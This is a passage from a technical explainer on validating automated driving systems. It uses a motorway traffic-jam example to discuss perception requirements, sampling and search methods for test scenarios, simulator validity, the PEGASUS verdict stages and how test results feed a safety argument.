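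Strictly speaking, no single component requirement follows from a vehicle requirement. The car must not hit the stationary tail, but several combinations of components can achieve this:

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance at which perception must report the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 181 m |
| 130 km/h | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 199 m |
| 130 km/h | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 235 m |
| 120 km/h | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 156 m |

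The 181 m becomes a requirement only after engineers have fixed the other three values. A safety argument has to go in the opposite direction and show that the vehicle meets its requirement if every component meets its own and the assumptions hold. Salay and colleagues express this mathematically. For each kind of dangerous scenario, they calculate the rate of crashes caused by perception by multiplying how often the scenario occurs, how often perception then produces a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.

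Suppose the safety target allows one such crash in 100 million hours of driving, and the car approaches a stationary jam once every 100 hours. If every dangerous sequence ends in a crash, perception may produce at most one per million approaches. The hypothetical network in the low sun and spray example produces about 26. Even if its developers completely solved the low sun problem, about six would remain. They therefore need to reduce the rate by a factor of about 26, starting with low sun.

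The result is valid only if all other components work as designed and the list of dangerous scenarios is nearly complete. For the remaining scenarios, Salay and colleagues suggest using an American list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful for errors that only a sensor would make.

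Salay and colleagues add a margin to the measured error rate to account for the limited size of the test set, but their formula gives a margin of zero if the network makes no errors. A network with a true miss rate of 0.3% would miss nothing in 1,000 independent images about 5% of the time, and its estimated miss rate would then be zero, even with the margin.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) casts doubt on how much perception requirements matter for vehicle safety. It found that safety depended mainly on how often the driving policy, which decides what the car does, failed after perception had worked. In some of its experiments, the policy failed in one hazard in a million when perception worked and in one in a thousand when it did not. At these rates, perception errors account for most of the risk only if perception fails in more than about one hazard in a thousand.

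This result depends on a policy that avoids a crash in 999 out of 1,000 perception failures. At an intersection, other drivers may brake or the hazard may clear, but a stationary jam behind a bend will still be there when the car arrives. If nearly every failure to detect the jam ends in a crash, perception becomes the larger risk when it fails more than about once in a million approaches.

Developers who retrain a network can keep the structure of the template by Salay and colleagues and only have to measure the error rates again. A change to the planner, however, can affect the requirement itself. If a new version enters the 600 m bend at 110 km/h instead of 120 km/h, it can stop in 132 m, and perception has 23 m more to recognise the jam. If it enters at 130 km/h, no perception system that relies on a direct view can meet the requirement.

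## Choosing which concrete scenarios to test

A requirement such as stopping before the tail of the jam applies to every combination of values in the logical scenario, but there are far too many combinations to simulate. The traffic jam example has 10 billion concrete scenarios (ten values for each of ten parameters). Simulating them in real time, at 30 seconds each, would take one simulator about 9,500 years. A thousand simulators would still need about nine and a half years, and the tests would have to be repeated for the next software version. Adding an eleventh parameter with ten values, such as the height of the sun, would multiply the number of scenarios and the simulation time by ten, a pattern of growth that engineers call the combinatorial explosion.

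Testing the stages of the driving task separately shrinks the parameter space, but testers still have to choose parameter values. In the flow chart of the PEGASUS method, they do this by applying a "variation method" to each logical scenario. Several variation methods exist, and they support very different claims.

### Representative values and pairs of values

Menzel and colleagues point to three techniques that Schuldt proposed for picking representative values. With equivalence classes, the tester divides each parameter's range into classes within which the system should behave similarly, and tests one value from each. Rainfall might have three classes: too light to matter, enough to wet the road, and enough to reduce visibility. Boundary value analysis adds the values at the edges of the classes, where programming mistakes tend to show up. Testing three values for each of ten parameters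 leaves 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 scenarios, or about 20 days of simulation.

The tester can then claim to have tested every class, but the value of that claim depends on how well the classes were chosen. The border between safe and dangerous rarely follows a single parameter. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a car turning right towards a pedestrian hidden by other vehicles. The dangerous cases formed a diagonal band, where the car's starting position and the pedestrian's waiting time combined to bring the car and pedestrian to the same place at once. Dividing either parameter alone would not match that band. Menzel and colleagues also note that Schuldt's approach cannot determine a meaningful test coverage.

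The remaining technique, combinatorial testing, underlies Amersbach and Winner's 3-wise coverage. The form that needs the fewest runs covers only pairs of values. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for a total of 4,500. One run covers 45 of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 100 runs. Doing it in exactly 100 is impossible, but a standard construction does it in 121, or about an hour of simulation.

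If two particular values cause a fault whenever they occur together, one of the 121 runs will trigger it. If the fault needs three particular values, the runs cover at most 121 of the 1,000 possible combinations and will probably miss it. A collision with the jam depends on at least three parameters (the two speeds and the distance), but it occurs over broad ranges rather than at single values, which makes it easier to find.

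ISO/PAS 21448 suggests combinatorial testing, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies the technique to sets of images, using it to decide which conditions a perception test set must combine. The paper focuses on individual tests rather than an average score.

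### Drawing scenarios as often as they occur

In random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws values from the distributions that the scenario database supplies. Common approaches to the jam then come up often and rare ones rarely. If *k* out of *N* runs fail, the estimated probability of failure per approach is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{with a relative standard error of about } \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

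where *p* is the true probability. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. An eleventh parameter therefore adds no runs, which is a great advantage over a grid. The cost depends instead on how rarely the system fails.

Suppose perception and planning together are allowed to fail in at most one approach in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take nearly three years on one simulator. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within about 10% would take 100 million runs, or 95 years, and nearly all of those runs would be uneventful.

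Neurohr and colleagues point out that anyone who samples this way assumes that a scenario's probability corresponds to its relevance for the safety argument. This assumption is largely right for estimating risk, as long as the estimate also accounts for severity. But it works poorly for finding faults, because a few thousand samples will contain hardly any of the unlikely combinations that could be dangerous.

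### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling keeps the risk estimate and saves most of the runs. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution *q*, which favours dangerous values, and then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the natural probability density of scenario *x*, each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

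Here the indicator **1**<sub>fail</sub> is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The distribution *q* must give some probability to every scenario that could fail.

In an invented example, heavy rain and a late view of the jam coincide in one approach in 10,000. One in 100 of these bad approaches ends in a crash, and no others do, so the true crash rate is one in a million. If the tester draws half of 20,000 runs from the bad approaches, about 100 runs end in a crash. Each crash has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is again one in a million. The error is about 10%, as with the 100 million ordinary runs, but the simulation takes a week instead of 95 years.

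This saving depends on knowing which scenarios are dangerous. A single crash among the 10,000 ordinary approaches would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. If there are no crashes among them, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that their crash rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The figure of one in a million therefore depends mostly on the tester's prior belief that ordinary approaches are safe. It also depends on the natural frequencies. If rain and a late view coincide three times as often as they do in the database, the true risk is three times the estimate.

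### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

Methods that look for danger directly need a scale on which one run is worse than another, and "crash or no crash" is too coarse. A criticality metric supplies one. The best known is time to collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines it as the shortest time until two road users would meet if both moved as predicted:

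$$\text{TTC}(t) = \min\big(\{\tau \ge 0 : d(t+\tau) = 0\} \cup \{\infty\}\big)$$

where *d* is the predicted distance between them. For two cars in one lane at constant speeds, this is the familiar gap divided by the difference in speed. A richer metric is the required deceleration, the measure that exposed the hopeless starts in the jam example. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, it depends on the difference in speed Δ*v* as well as on the time to collision:

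$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

so two situations with the same time to collision can need very different braking.

ASAM's *11.8 Traffic jam*, an example scenario for OpenSCENARIO, has the ego vehicle driving at 130 km/h with the nearest stationary vehicle 145 m ahead. Assuming that this vehicle is in its path, the table compares the case with a slower approach from the same logical scenario:

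| | Ego at 130 km/h, jam stationary, 145 m | Ego at 80 km/h, jam at 30 km/h, 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 4.0 s | 3.6 s |
| Required deceleration | 4.5 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| Possible on the wet road (3.9 m/s²)? | No | Yes |

The slower approach has the shorter time to collision, but moderate braking prevents a crash. In the faster approach, the car cannot stop in time on a wet road even if it brakes immediately. A program that minimised time to collision would therefore wrongly rank the slower approach as more dangerous.

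Neither metric shows the danger when a car follows a van 10 m behind at the same speed. Until the van brakes, the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. The worst time to collision covers this case by taking the shortest time to collision over all the movements that both vehicles could physically make. If the van could brake at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle accelerated at 2 m/s², they would collide after 1.4 seconds, although cars seldom do this. According to the review, such cautious metrics catch every critical situation but also flag many harmless ones, so they are better suited to a first pass through recordings than to a final assessment.

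### Searching for the worst cases

Once every run has a score, finding dangerous scenarios becomes an optimisation problem. In Bayesian optimisation, a program first simulates a few scenarios spread over the parameter space. It then fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at every untested point and the uncertainty of each prediction. The program uses an acquisition rule to pick the next scenario, simulates it, refits the model and repeats.

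The acquisition rule strongly affects how widely the search explores. "Probability of improvement" picks the point most likely to be worse than the worst case so far, so it tends to stay near failures it has already found. Thompson sampling draws a random function consistent with the results to date and tests where that function peaks, which sends more runs into unexplored areas.

*Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (Molin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) compared a related search with Halton sampling, which spreads points evenly and ignores earlier results. In a motorway simulation, a car with a simple emergency brake followed another car that braked abruptly. The researchers varied the following car's speed and the distance at which its emergency brake triggered. In 70 runs each, the search found 11 violations of a safe-distance rule and Halton sampling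 found two. The difference is large, but it comes from one comparison with two parameters, and the search's points clustered at high speed and short trigger distance, which was an obvious place to look.

Maximising danger can also produce situations that no car could handle. Molin and colleagues therefore limit how hard the lead car may brake, and a run in which it exceeds that limit does not count against the ego vehicle. This exemption applies only within a set period, so if the lead car brakes too hard later, that does not excuse an earlier mistake by the ego vehicle.

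In a larger experiment at the Politecnico di Milano, described in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner that approaches a slower car on a straight two-lane road. They first ran a full grid over the two speeds and the initial distance, and then a larger grid that added the car's position in the lane, wind and grip. The planner treated its distance from the other car as a hard constraint, so the two never collided. But it sometimes drove off the road or found no solution from the starting position, and a search based on collisions would have missed these failures.

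| | Three parameters | Six parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the grid | 1,331 | 19,800 |
| Car left the road | 56 | 6,174 |
| No solution at the start | 52 | 720 |
| Random draws from the grid until both failures appear (average, calculated) | 37 | 28 |

With three parameters and Thompson sampling, Bayesian optimisation found both kinds of failure in fewer than 100 runs on average. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the framework needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid. That is true, but the comparison favours the search, which stopped at the first example of each failure while the grid ran to the end. As the last row shows, random draws would have found both kinds in about 37 runs. With six parameters they would have needed about 28, fewer than the search's 30 initial seed runs. Random draws are enough to find a failure when several per cent of all scenarios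 fail.

Search is useful when failures are rare. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) used test results to map the dangerous parts of a parameter space, and compared maps based on random points with maps based on an optimised search. The search gave better maps, most clearly with four parameters. In that case, almost none of the random points were dangerous, and the resulting map scored 0.029 on the F2 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed danger more heavily than false alarms. A mature motorway function should fail far less often than the planner in Milan, so search would probably help there too.

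Another approach uses reinforcement learning, in which simulated road users learn by trial and error to provoke failures. Awasthi and colleagues cite one such method that found failures 92% faster than static tests. They object that the training has to start again whenever the driving function changes, and that poorly constrained simulated road users behave in ways no real driver would.

Testers can also use a language model to write scenarios, which may include events that no existing parameter covers. But nobody knows how likely the model is to produce a given scenario, so testers cannot calculate the weights for importance sampling. Such scenarios seem more useful as candidates for the catalogue than as a sample for making estimates.

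### Between the tested points

All of these methods are used to test a finite number of concrete scenarios and draw conclusions about the rest. Neurohr and colleagues identified assumptions that these conclusions require. The one with the widest consequences is smoothness, which means that a small change in the parameters should cause only a small change in the result.

Where smoothness holds, it can be very useful. Suppose the result *f* is the distance left between the stopped car and the jam, and a constant *L* limits how fast it can change:

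$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

Suppose a car approaches a traffic jam at 80 to 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. Each additional km/h lengthens its stopping distance by at most 2.7 m. Ten evenly spaced test speeds across this range are 5.6 km/h apart, so every speed is within 2.8 km/h of a tested one. If the car stops with 8 m to spare in all ten tests, it cannot hit the jam at any speed in between, as long as the other parameters stay fixed. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Hungar to extrapolate from test results in this way and to search systematically for where the extrapolation is no longer valid.

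Even conventional software has points where a small change in the scenario causes a jump in behaviour. A planner that decides between following and overtaking may behave completely differently on either side of the decision. Learned perception is worse, because a minor change in the image can cause a jump anywhere. If the network recognises the jam at 110 m instead of 181 m at one untested speed, the 8 m margin from the neighbouring tests does not hold at that speed.

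*Paracosm* (2019) presents a tool for testing driving systems in simulation. In one example, a network trained to follow a red car drove best in light and fog similar to its training conditions, and small changes in those conditions led it to miss cars.

Mori, Liang and colleagues studied grid-based testing in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They tested a standard perception network at the points of a grid and used the results to predict its behaviour in between, according to the survey by Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues. Outliers and fluctuations made the predictions unreliable. A finer grid reduced the error at first, but below a certain step size it stopped helping. Worse cases than any on the grid can therefore lie between its points, and a tester cannot rely on a finer grid to reveal them.

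Mori and colleagues suggest that optimisation or sampling from distributions might solve the problem. For optimisation this is doubtful, at least in its usual form. The Gaussian process used by Awasthi and colleagues assumes that the results of two runs, which differ by δ in one parameter, have the correlation

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ is a length that the program estimates from the data. If ℓ is 2 mm of rain per hour, runs at 2.0 and 2.5 mm/h have a correlation of 0.97. After good results at 2 and 3 mm/h, the model treats the value in between as nearly settled and sends no run there. Random sampling does not need smoothness for its estimate. An outlier that occupies one thousandth of all approaches will turn up in 3,000 draws with a probability of 95%, wherever it is.

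### Thresholds and separate dangerous regions

Neurohr and colleagues also require a valid threshold, the score at which a run starts to count as critical. With a time-to-collision threshold of 3.8 seconds, the slow approach to the jam would be critical, but the one that ends in a crash on the wet road would not. They cite work that fits thresholds to scenarios that people have rated by hand. This ties the threshold to human judgement, but one chosen for human drivers may not suit a car that reacts in half a second.

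Finally, the search has to reach every separate dangerous region. Awasthi and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a search can miss one. A search using probability of improvement as its rule and sideways displacement as its score missed one of the two kinds of failure in five out of ten attempts. When the planner found no solution, the simulated car never moved, so the score rated these failures the same as a car perfectly centred in its lane. The same rule missed one kind in two out of ten attempts when the score was the planner's error status. Thompson sampling found both kinds every time. With six parameters, one Thompson sampling search based on displacement alone needed 472 runs, and alternating between the two scores made the method more dependable.

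Neurohr and colleagues suggest repeating a search from different starting points. If each attempt misses a region half the time, five independent attempts all miss it only about 3% of the time. However, a tester with a new system does not know how many regions there are, and so does not know when to stop. Awasthi and colleagues could stop after finding two regions because they knew from the grid that there were only two.

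A search can find only dangers that its parameters influence and the simulator computes. Molin and colleagues varied two parameters and left more than 25 others, such as the vehicle model and the exact starting position, out of the search. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that, in sampling-based testing, users generally choose the parameters themselves rather than taking them directly from crash records.

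### Finding faults and estimating risk

Search suits developers who want to find faults. They can fix each one and search again, and it does not matter that the test runs are unlike normal traffic. But because the runs are unlike normal traffic, the results are almost no use for estimating risk. In Molin and colleagues' experiment, 16% of the runs from the search and 3% of those from Halton sampling violated the rule. Neither figure is a failure rate on the road, because the search favoured dangerous values and Halton sampling gave all values equal weight.

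Many of the cases a search returns are also versions of the same fault, which is a nuisance for anyone who has to rebuild them on a proving ground. Schütt, Otten and Sax grouped about 400 simulated runs by how they unfolded and kept the extreme cases and a typical one from each group, 32 in all. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps only the centre of each group of hazardous scenarios. This seems riskier, since the centre is an average and may be milder than the worst case.

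To estimate risk, testers need random or importance sampling and trustworthy parameter distributions. Combinatorial tests are quick enough to run on every software version, but passing them doesn't establish a probability of failure. The methods work best together. A search can show where the highway chauffeur fails, and importance sampling can then concentrate its runs there. Testers should still spend a good share of the runs on ordinary approaches to the jam, because only these can expose a dangerous region the search did not reach.

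## Running the tests and judging the results

Once testers have chosen which approaches to the traffic jam to run, they decide where to run them. A simulator can run thousands overnight, but its rain, tyres and radar are only models. On a proving ground these are real, but testers have to set up every run and can't choose the weather. PEGASUS used both, along with drives on public roads.

### Simulator, proving ground and public road

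Engineers tested the highway chauffeur's software in simulation, without the car, on every logical scenario. According to Steininger, the aims were to search for safety violations, find the borders of the regions where they occur, and report how much the runs had covered.

On the proving ground, engineers tested the complete vehicle, including its brakes and steering, in a smaller set of scenarios. They took critical cases from the simulation and added others by hand, such as tests from the UN steering regulation or consumer rating programmes.

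The automatically controlled car ahead had a safety driver and a dead man's switch. Such cars used to need a robot to work the steering wheel and pedals. iMAR Navigation's *Highly Automated Driving* describes a system that drives them through their built-in actuators instead. For one of the cut-ins, the testers used a guided soft target, a moving dummy that the vehicle under test can hit without serious damage.

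The drives on public roads, which were not tied to the catalogue, could also lead to new simulated tests. For example, if a mattress fell off a trailer near the tail of the jam, this would count as one of the "surprises" in Steininger's chart, and engineers could replay the recording in the simulator.

This division of work does not determine whether a particular test needs a real component, such as a radar. Bosch commissioned TU Braunschweig to develop a finer method, which describes each test set-up by which elements are real, emulated or simulated. Engineers first write down what the test requires and pick the set-ups that fit. They then check whether the simulated elements are accurate enough, discard combinations that cannot work together, estimate the cost of the rest and choose the cheapest. After the run, they check the set-up's validity again. A test of the planner may need only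 a simulated radar, but testing whether the radar detects a truck through spray requires a real one.

The researchers tried the method on a simple cut-in. However, Bosch reports that no validity metrics were available for sensor models or simulations, so the researchers had no metric for the accuracy check.

### Replaying real runs in the simulator

In the PEGASUS poster *Verification*, Groh, Wagner and colleagues write that testers cannot drive the whole test volume on real roads or validate a simulation as a whole. They propose "cross-verification", which means running the same scenario on real roads and in simulation and comparing the results.

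A test car first drives the scenario with the automated function switched on. It records its sensor data, while precise satellite positioning supplies the true positions. Engineers turn the recording into a simulated scenario in which the other vehicles follow fixed paths and the function drives freely after the start. They then run the same software in the simulator and compare the result with the test drive, using criticality metrics such as the time to collision and the time left to avoid one. If the two runs agree, engineers may use the simulator to test variations of that scenario.

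The comparison exposed errors that make the simulated car look better than the real one. When engineers built the scenario from the true positions, the function received perfect information and drove better than it had on the road. Building the scenario from the sensor data only partly solved this, because a scenario description gives each vehicle one consistent path. If the real sensors lost the last vehicle for half a second, the description might fill the gap, and the simulation would not reproduce it. Comparing the recorded and simulated object lists helps reveal missed vehicles and "ghosts" that were never there.

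### Checking models separately and together

The simulator needs models of the sensors, the vehicle and the traffic. Bosch's camera model starts with a list of every object in the simulated scene. It removes those that are out of view or behind other vehicles, adds noise, and makes detection less likely with distance, rain and fog. Engineers can then test a planner with imperfect information. But the model produces no images, so it cannot be used to test whether a neural network recognises a particular truck.

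A physical camera model would produce images with realistic glare and shadows. Bosch put the minimum at 8 megapixels, 20 bits per colour channel and 30 to 60 images a second, or 14 to 29 gigabits a second for one camera. The project ended before Bosch could build the model.

PEGASUS worked out how to validate a sensor model. Engineers would record a real scenario, rebuild it in the simulator and compare the simulated sensor's output statistically with the real sensor's. The project never carried this out, even as an example, which left a serious gap in a method that relies heavily on simulation. Rebuilding the scenario requires the exact shape and path of every object, and the project did not have the means to measure these.

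SET Level and VVM worked on this problem for lidar. Galbas and colleagues describe a robot arm that collected lidar and reference measurements under many conditions. A simulator then reproduced the measurements, using SET Level's interfaces for the sensor model and a validated database of materials. The database was needed because glossy paint and asphalt reflect laser light differently. VVM specified these checks in the same format as its tests of the driving system.

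Validating each model alone is not enough, because coupling between models can also distort the results. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, raise this concern, and even simple addition of errors can cause trouble. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary jam at 130 km/h and, in reality, can brake at 4 m/s². Three invented errors all favour the simulated car:

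| Error in the simulation | Distance gained |
|---|---|
| Tyres grip 5% too well | 7.8 m |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s too early | 3.6 m |
| Sensor reports the jam 5 m too early | 5.0 m |
| All three | 16.4 m |

If the simulated car stops with 10 m to spare, the real car would still stop in time with any one of these errors, but with all three it would hit the traffic jam.

The software that connects the models needs checking too. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that every part of a toolchain used to test safety-critical decisions is subject to tool qualification under ISO 26262. Developers have to specify what they use each tool for and show that it meets that specification. Tool qualification can catch a program that miscalculates a braking distance, but someone still has to validate the friction value used in the calculation.

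### How far a validated simulation can stretch

A model can only be "sufficiently valid" for a particular purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore give each model a validity domain, the set of conditions under which it is accurate enough, and write it down as a contract. The contract has an assumption *A* about the conditions and a guarantee *G* about the result. For example, a tyre model's contract might guarantee that braking distances are accurate to within 3% if the friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.9.

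Each test case gets a contract as well, stating the conditions it will create and the accuracy it needs. The combined contract of the models, (*A*<sub>M</sub>, *G*<sub>M</sub>), is good enough for the test's contract, (*A*<sub>T</sub>, *G*<sub>T</sub>), if

$$A_M \supseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad G_M \subseteq G_T$$

The models have to work in all the test's conditions and be at least as accurate as the test requires. The tyre model would be suitable for a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a permitted error of 5%, but not for a coefficient of 0.3, however well it had performed elsewhere. The contracts can also supply monitors that check during the run whether conditions have left the validity domain.

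Engineers still have to find the borders of that domain by experiment. The jam example has ten parameters, so testing only the combinations of their lowest and highest values would take 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 real set-ups, some with rain that a proving ground cannot easily produce. Between measured points, engineers have to assume that the simulation error changes smoothly. As with the test results themselves, this assumption is reasonable for a tyre within its normal range but much less so for learned perception. A simulator that matches the real car in light and heavy rain may therefore still be wrong in moderate rain.

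### The 2026 standard for virtual test environments

There was no international standard for deciding whether a simulator is trustworthy until ISO/PAS 34506 appeared on 7 October 2026. ISO (2026) describes it as a qualification scheme for virtual test environments, with criteria and procedures for both open-loop and closed-loop use. In an open loop, the system's output does not affect what the system encounters next, as when a perception program processes a fixed recording. In a closed loop, the output does affect it, as when the simulated car brakes and its distance from the jam changes.

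Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes a scheme with three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, the process used to develop it, and how people use it. The last level matters because a tester could simulate rain with a simulator that is accurate only on dry roads. The scheme is also meant to support evidence for vehicle approval.

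The standard explicitly excludes the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, and does not assess the driving system. A manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence for its tyre and camera models. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

### The four-stage verdict

However accurate a simulator is, testers still have to judge how the car behaved. PEGASUS did this in four stages, checking whether the car kept a safe distance, whether it avoided a collision, whether it caused the critical situation, and whether it did what it could to reduce the harm.

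Suppose the highway chauffeur is driving at 100 km/h in the middle lane of the wet motorway. A car travelling at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane moves into the middle lane 5 m ahead to escape the jam, and keeps its speed. If the chauffeur starts braking after half a second, at 4 m/s², it would need a gap of 6.6 m to avoid hitting the car.

| Stage | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | Fail | 5 m at 100 km/h is less than 0.2 seconds |
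| Collision | Fail | The cars touch |
| Causality | Pass | The other driver moved into a gap that was too small |
| Mitigation | Pass | Braking cuts the impact speed from 20 to 13 km/h |

The numbers are invented, but Steininger gives an example with exactly this pattern, and its overall verdict is a pass. Software rates the stages at each moment of the run and then combines the results. The stages contribute in different ways, so two failures and two passes need not balance out.

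Such a rule makes sense because no car can avoid every collision. If every collision counted as a failure, a car that braked at once but still crashed would get the same result as one that never braked.

People riding in a car driven by the chauffeur system may see it differently, since they have been in a crash whoever caused it. The ethics commission's criterion, a positive balance of risk, also concerns damage rather than blame. A system could pass thousands of runs that end in collisions it didn't cause and still have more accidents than human drivers. It seems right to accept the pass as a judgement of the car's conduct, as long as the collision still counts in the estimate of risk.

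The chauffeur might also have prevented the situation. An attentive driver could see the right-hand lane slowing down, expect a car to pull out, and slow to 90 km/h. At that speed, avoiding the other car would take only 2.4 m, and there would be no collision.

Bosch's proposal for judging causality distinguishes three kinds of conduct: failing to reduce an existing danger, creating one directly, and failing to anticipate one. In its example, a car approaches a slow truck while a faster car comes up in the left-hand lane. Early on, either driver could speed up or slow down, and it is hard to call any choice wrong. Once the first car pulls out without warning, the faster one can only brake. Late reactions are therefore much easier to judge than poor anticipation. Bosch considers people instinctively good at anticipating danger.

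The partners decided that they could not finish a causality metric before the project ended, and left it to successor projects. As a result, the stage that can turn a collision into a pass was the least well defined. Bosch's own report shows how easy it is to get a verdict wrong. In a table for an example with three cars, Bosch blames the first for following too closely and the second for cutting in, and clears the third, which brakes hard. The text then states that the second car could pass the test, though Bosch presumably meant the third.

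### From many verdicts to one statement

The simplest summary is the success ratio, the share of runs that the car passed. Suppose the car passes 9,900 of 10,000 difficult approaches to the jam, or 99%. If testers add 90,000 approaches on a clear, dry road and it passes them all, the ratio rises to 99.9% although the car has not changed. Bosch describes a related error in which a metric wrongly marks harmless situations as critical. The results then overstate how many critical situations the car handled.

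The purpose of a test also affects how its result counts. In Bosch's analysis, a pass in a comparison with human drivers supports the safety argument, while a failure is neutral. In tests for new dangers created by the automation, a failure counts against the system and a pass is neutral. If one scenario belongs to both groups, a tester could assign a failure to the human comparison so that it is treated as neutral.

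A more useful summary estimates the probability of a critical outcome, such as a collision, for each logical scenario. Testers draw *n* runs independently from the scenario's real-world distribution and count the *k* critical ones. The estimate is *k*/*n*, and its upper 95% confidence bound *p*<sub>U</sub> is the probability at which so few critical outcomes would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

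With two collisions in 50,000 approaches to the jam, the estimate is 4 collisions per 100,000 approaches and the upper bound is 12.6. The formula applies only to runs drawn in this way, not to results from a search or from importance sampling.

The result depends on the logical scenario, the distribution of its parameters, the software version, the definition of "critical" and the simulator. The bound accounts only for random sampling error. If the real sensors fail to detect the jam in an additional 10 out of 100,000 approaches, and the simulated ones never do, the true figure is about 14 in 100,000. That is above the bound, and more simulated runs would not reveal the discrepancy.

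To get a rate per hour of driving, testers multiply each probability by how often the scenario occurs and add the results:

$$R = \sum_j f_j\,p_j$$

Here *f*<sub>j</sub> is how often scenario *j* occurs per hour and *p*<sub>j</sub> is its probability of a critical outcome. If the car approaches such a jam once every 100 hours, the bound of 12.6 in 100,000 corresponds to at most one collision in about 790,000 hours from jams alone. With ten independent 95% bounds, one per scenario, the chance that at least one is too low is about 40%. Using 99.5% bounds keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more, but raises the bound for the jam to 18.5 in 100,000.

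The frequencies are the harder part, since they depend on how the car itself drives. Bosch divides the probability of an accident into three factors:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{pot. critical}) \times P(\text{critical} \mid \text{pot. critical}) \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{critical})$$

Scenario tests mainly estimate the last factor. Recordings of human drivers may give the wrong values for the other two. A chauffeur that keeps a longer distance leaves more room for other cars to cut in, so it may face cut-ins more often than people do. It may also be worse at keeping a situation from becoming critical.

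The PEGASUS partners gave up on a single number for the safety of the system because they could not guarantee that the list of scenarios was complete or determine how often a concrete scenario occurs. Bosch adds that such a number would be hard to compare between products. If it covers only the scenarios that each system is designed for, a modest system can score as well as a far more capable one. If it covers every motorway scenario, a system that handles many scenarios badly can score higher than one that handles a few safely. Bosch considered comparing the car with a reference performance in each scenario, but this requires an agreed reference for every one.

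### The safety argument

Without a single number, a manufacturer has to explain how its separate results support the claim that the car is safe. PEGASUS arranged this explanation in five layers. The jam example shows how they connect:

| Layer | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Acceptance model | What leads the public to accept automated driving | People expect it to reduce harm |
| 1 Top-level safety goals | Goals that the system has to meet for acceptance | A positive balance of risk compared with human drivers |
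| 2 Logical structure | Links between goals, methods and results | Handling approaches to jams safely contributes to the goal |
| 3 Methods and tools | How engineers carry out the argument | Simulation, checked against proving-ground runs |
| 4 Evidence | Results that support the goals | Two collisions in 50,000 simulated approaches, with the bound and its conditions |

Even fifty thousand test runs are not evidence unless they can be traced back to a goal. Claims also need adequate results to support them. Bosch warns that "unfounded" arguments, which lack such results, would lead the method to systematically accept systems whose risks are unacceptable.

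VVM kept the layers and worked out how requirements pass down through them. Roland Galbas, the project's coordinator, explained in 2020 that engineers use laws, ethical rules and traffic data to define safe behaviour. They then break that definition down into requirements for functions and components, and pass the test results back up the same path.

Contracts connect the components, just as they connect simulation models in the work of Braun and colleagues. Suppose the planner relies on perception to report a stationary vehicle at 181 m in up to 10 mm of rain per hour. A new radar system that guarantees 190 m in the same rain fits the contract, so engineers can keep the test results for the unchanged planner. If the new radar guarantees 200 m but only in up to 5 mm of rain per hour, it does not fit, and the manufacturer can exclude heavier rain from the operating conditions, slow the car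 down or choose another radar.

VVM also aimed to move tests into simulation wherever possible, while keeping several independent "pillars" of evidence: audits, virtual tests, tests with a human driver in the loop, track tests and drives in real traffic. An audit can reveal that a company never checked its friction values, which no simulated run would show. Adding real drives helps only if their errors differ from those of the simulations. If a camera model is based on drives in fine weather and the road test also takes place in fine weather, both can miss the same problem with spray.

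Valid statistical proof is still impossible before market launch, as Steininger admitted. But Steininger also claimed in the same talk that the test concept ensures, by way of example, at least human driving performance. Both statements can be true only if "ensures" means that the manufacturer has a reasoned case, not a measured accident rate.

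## Estimating what the catalogue has missed

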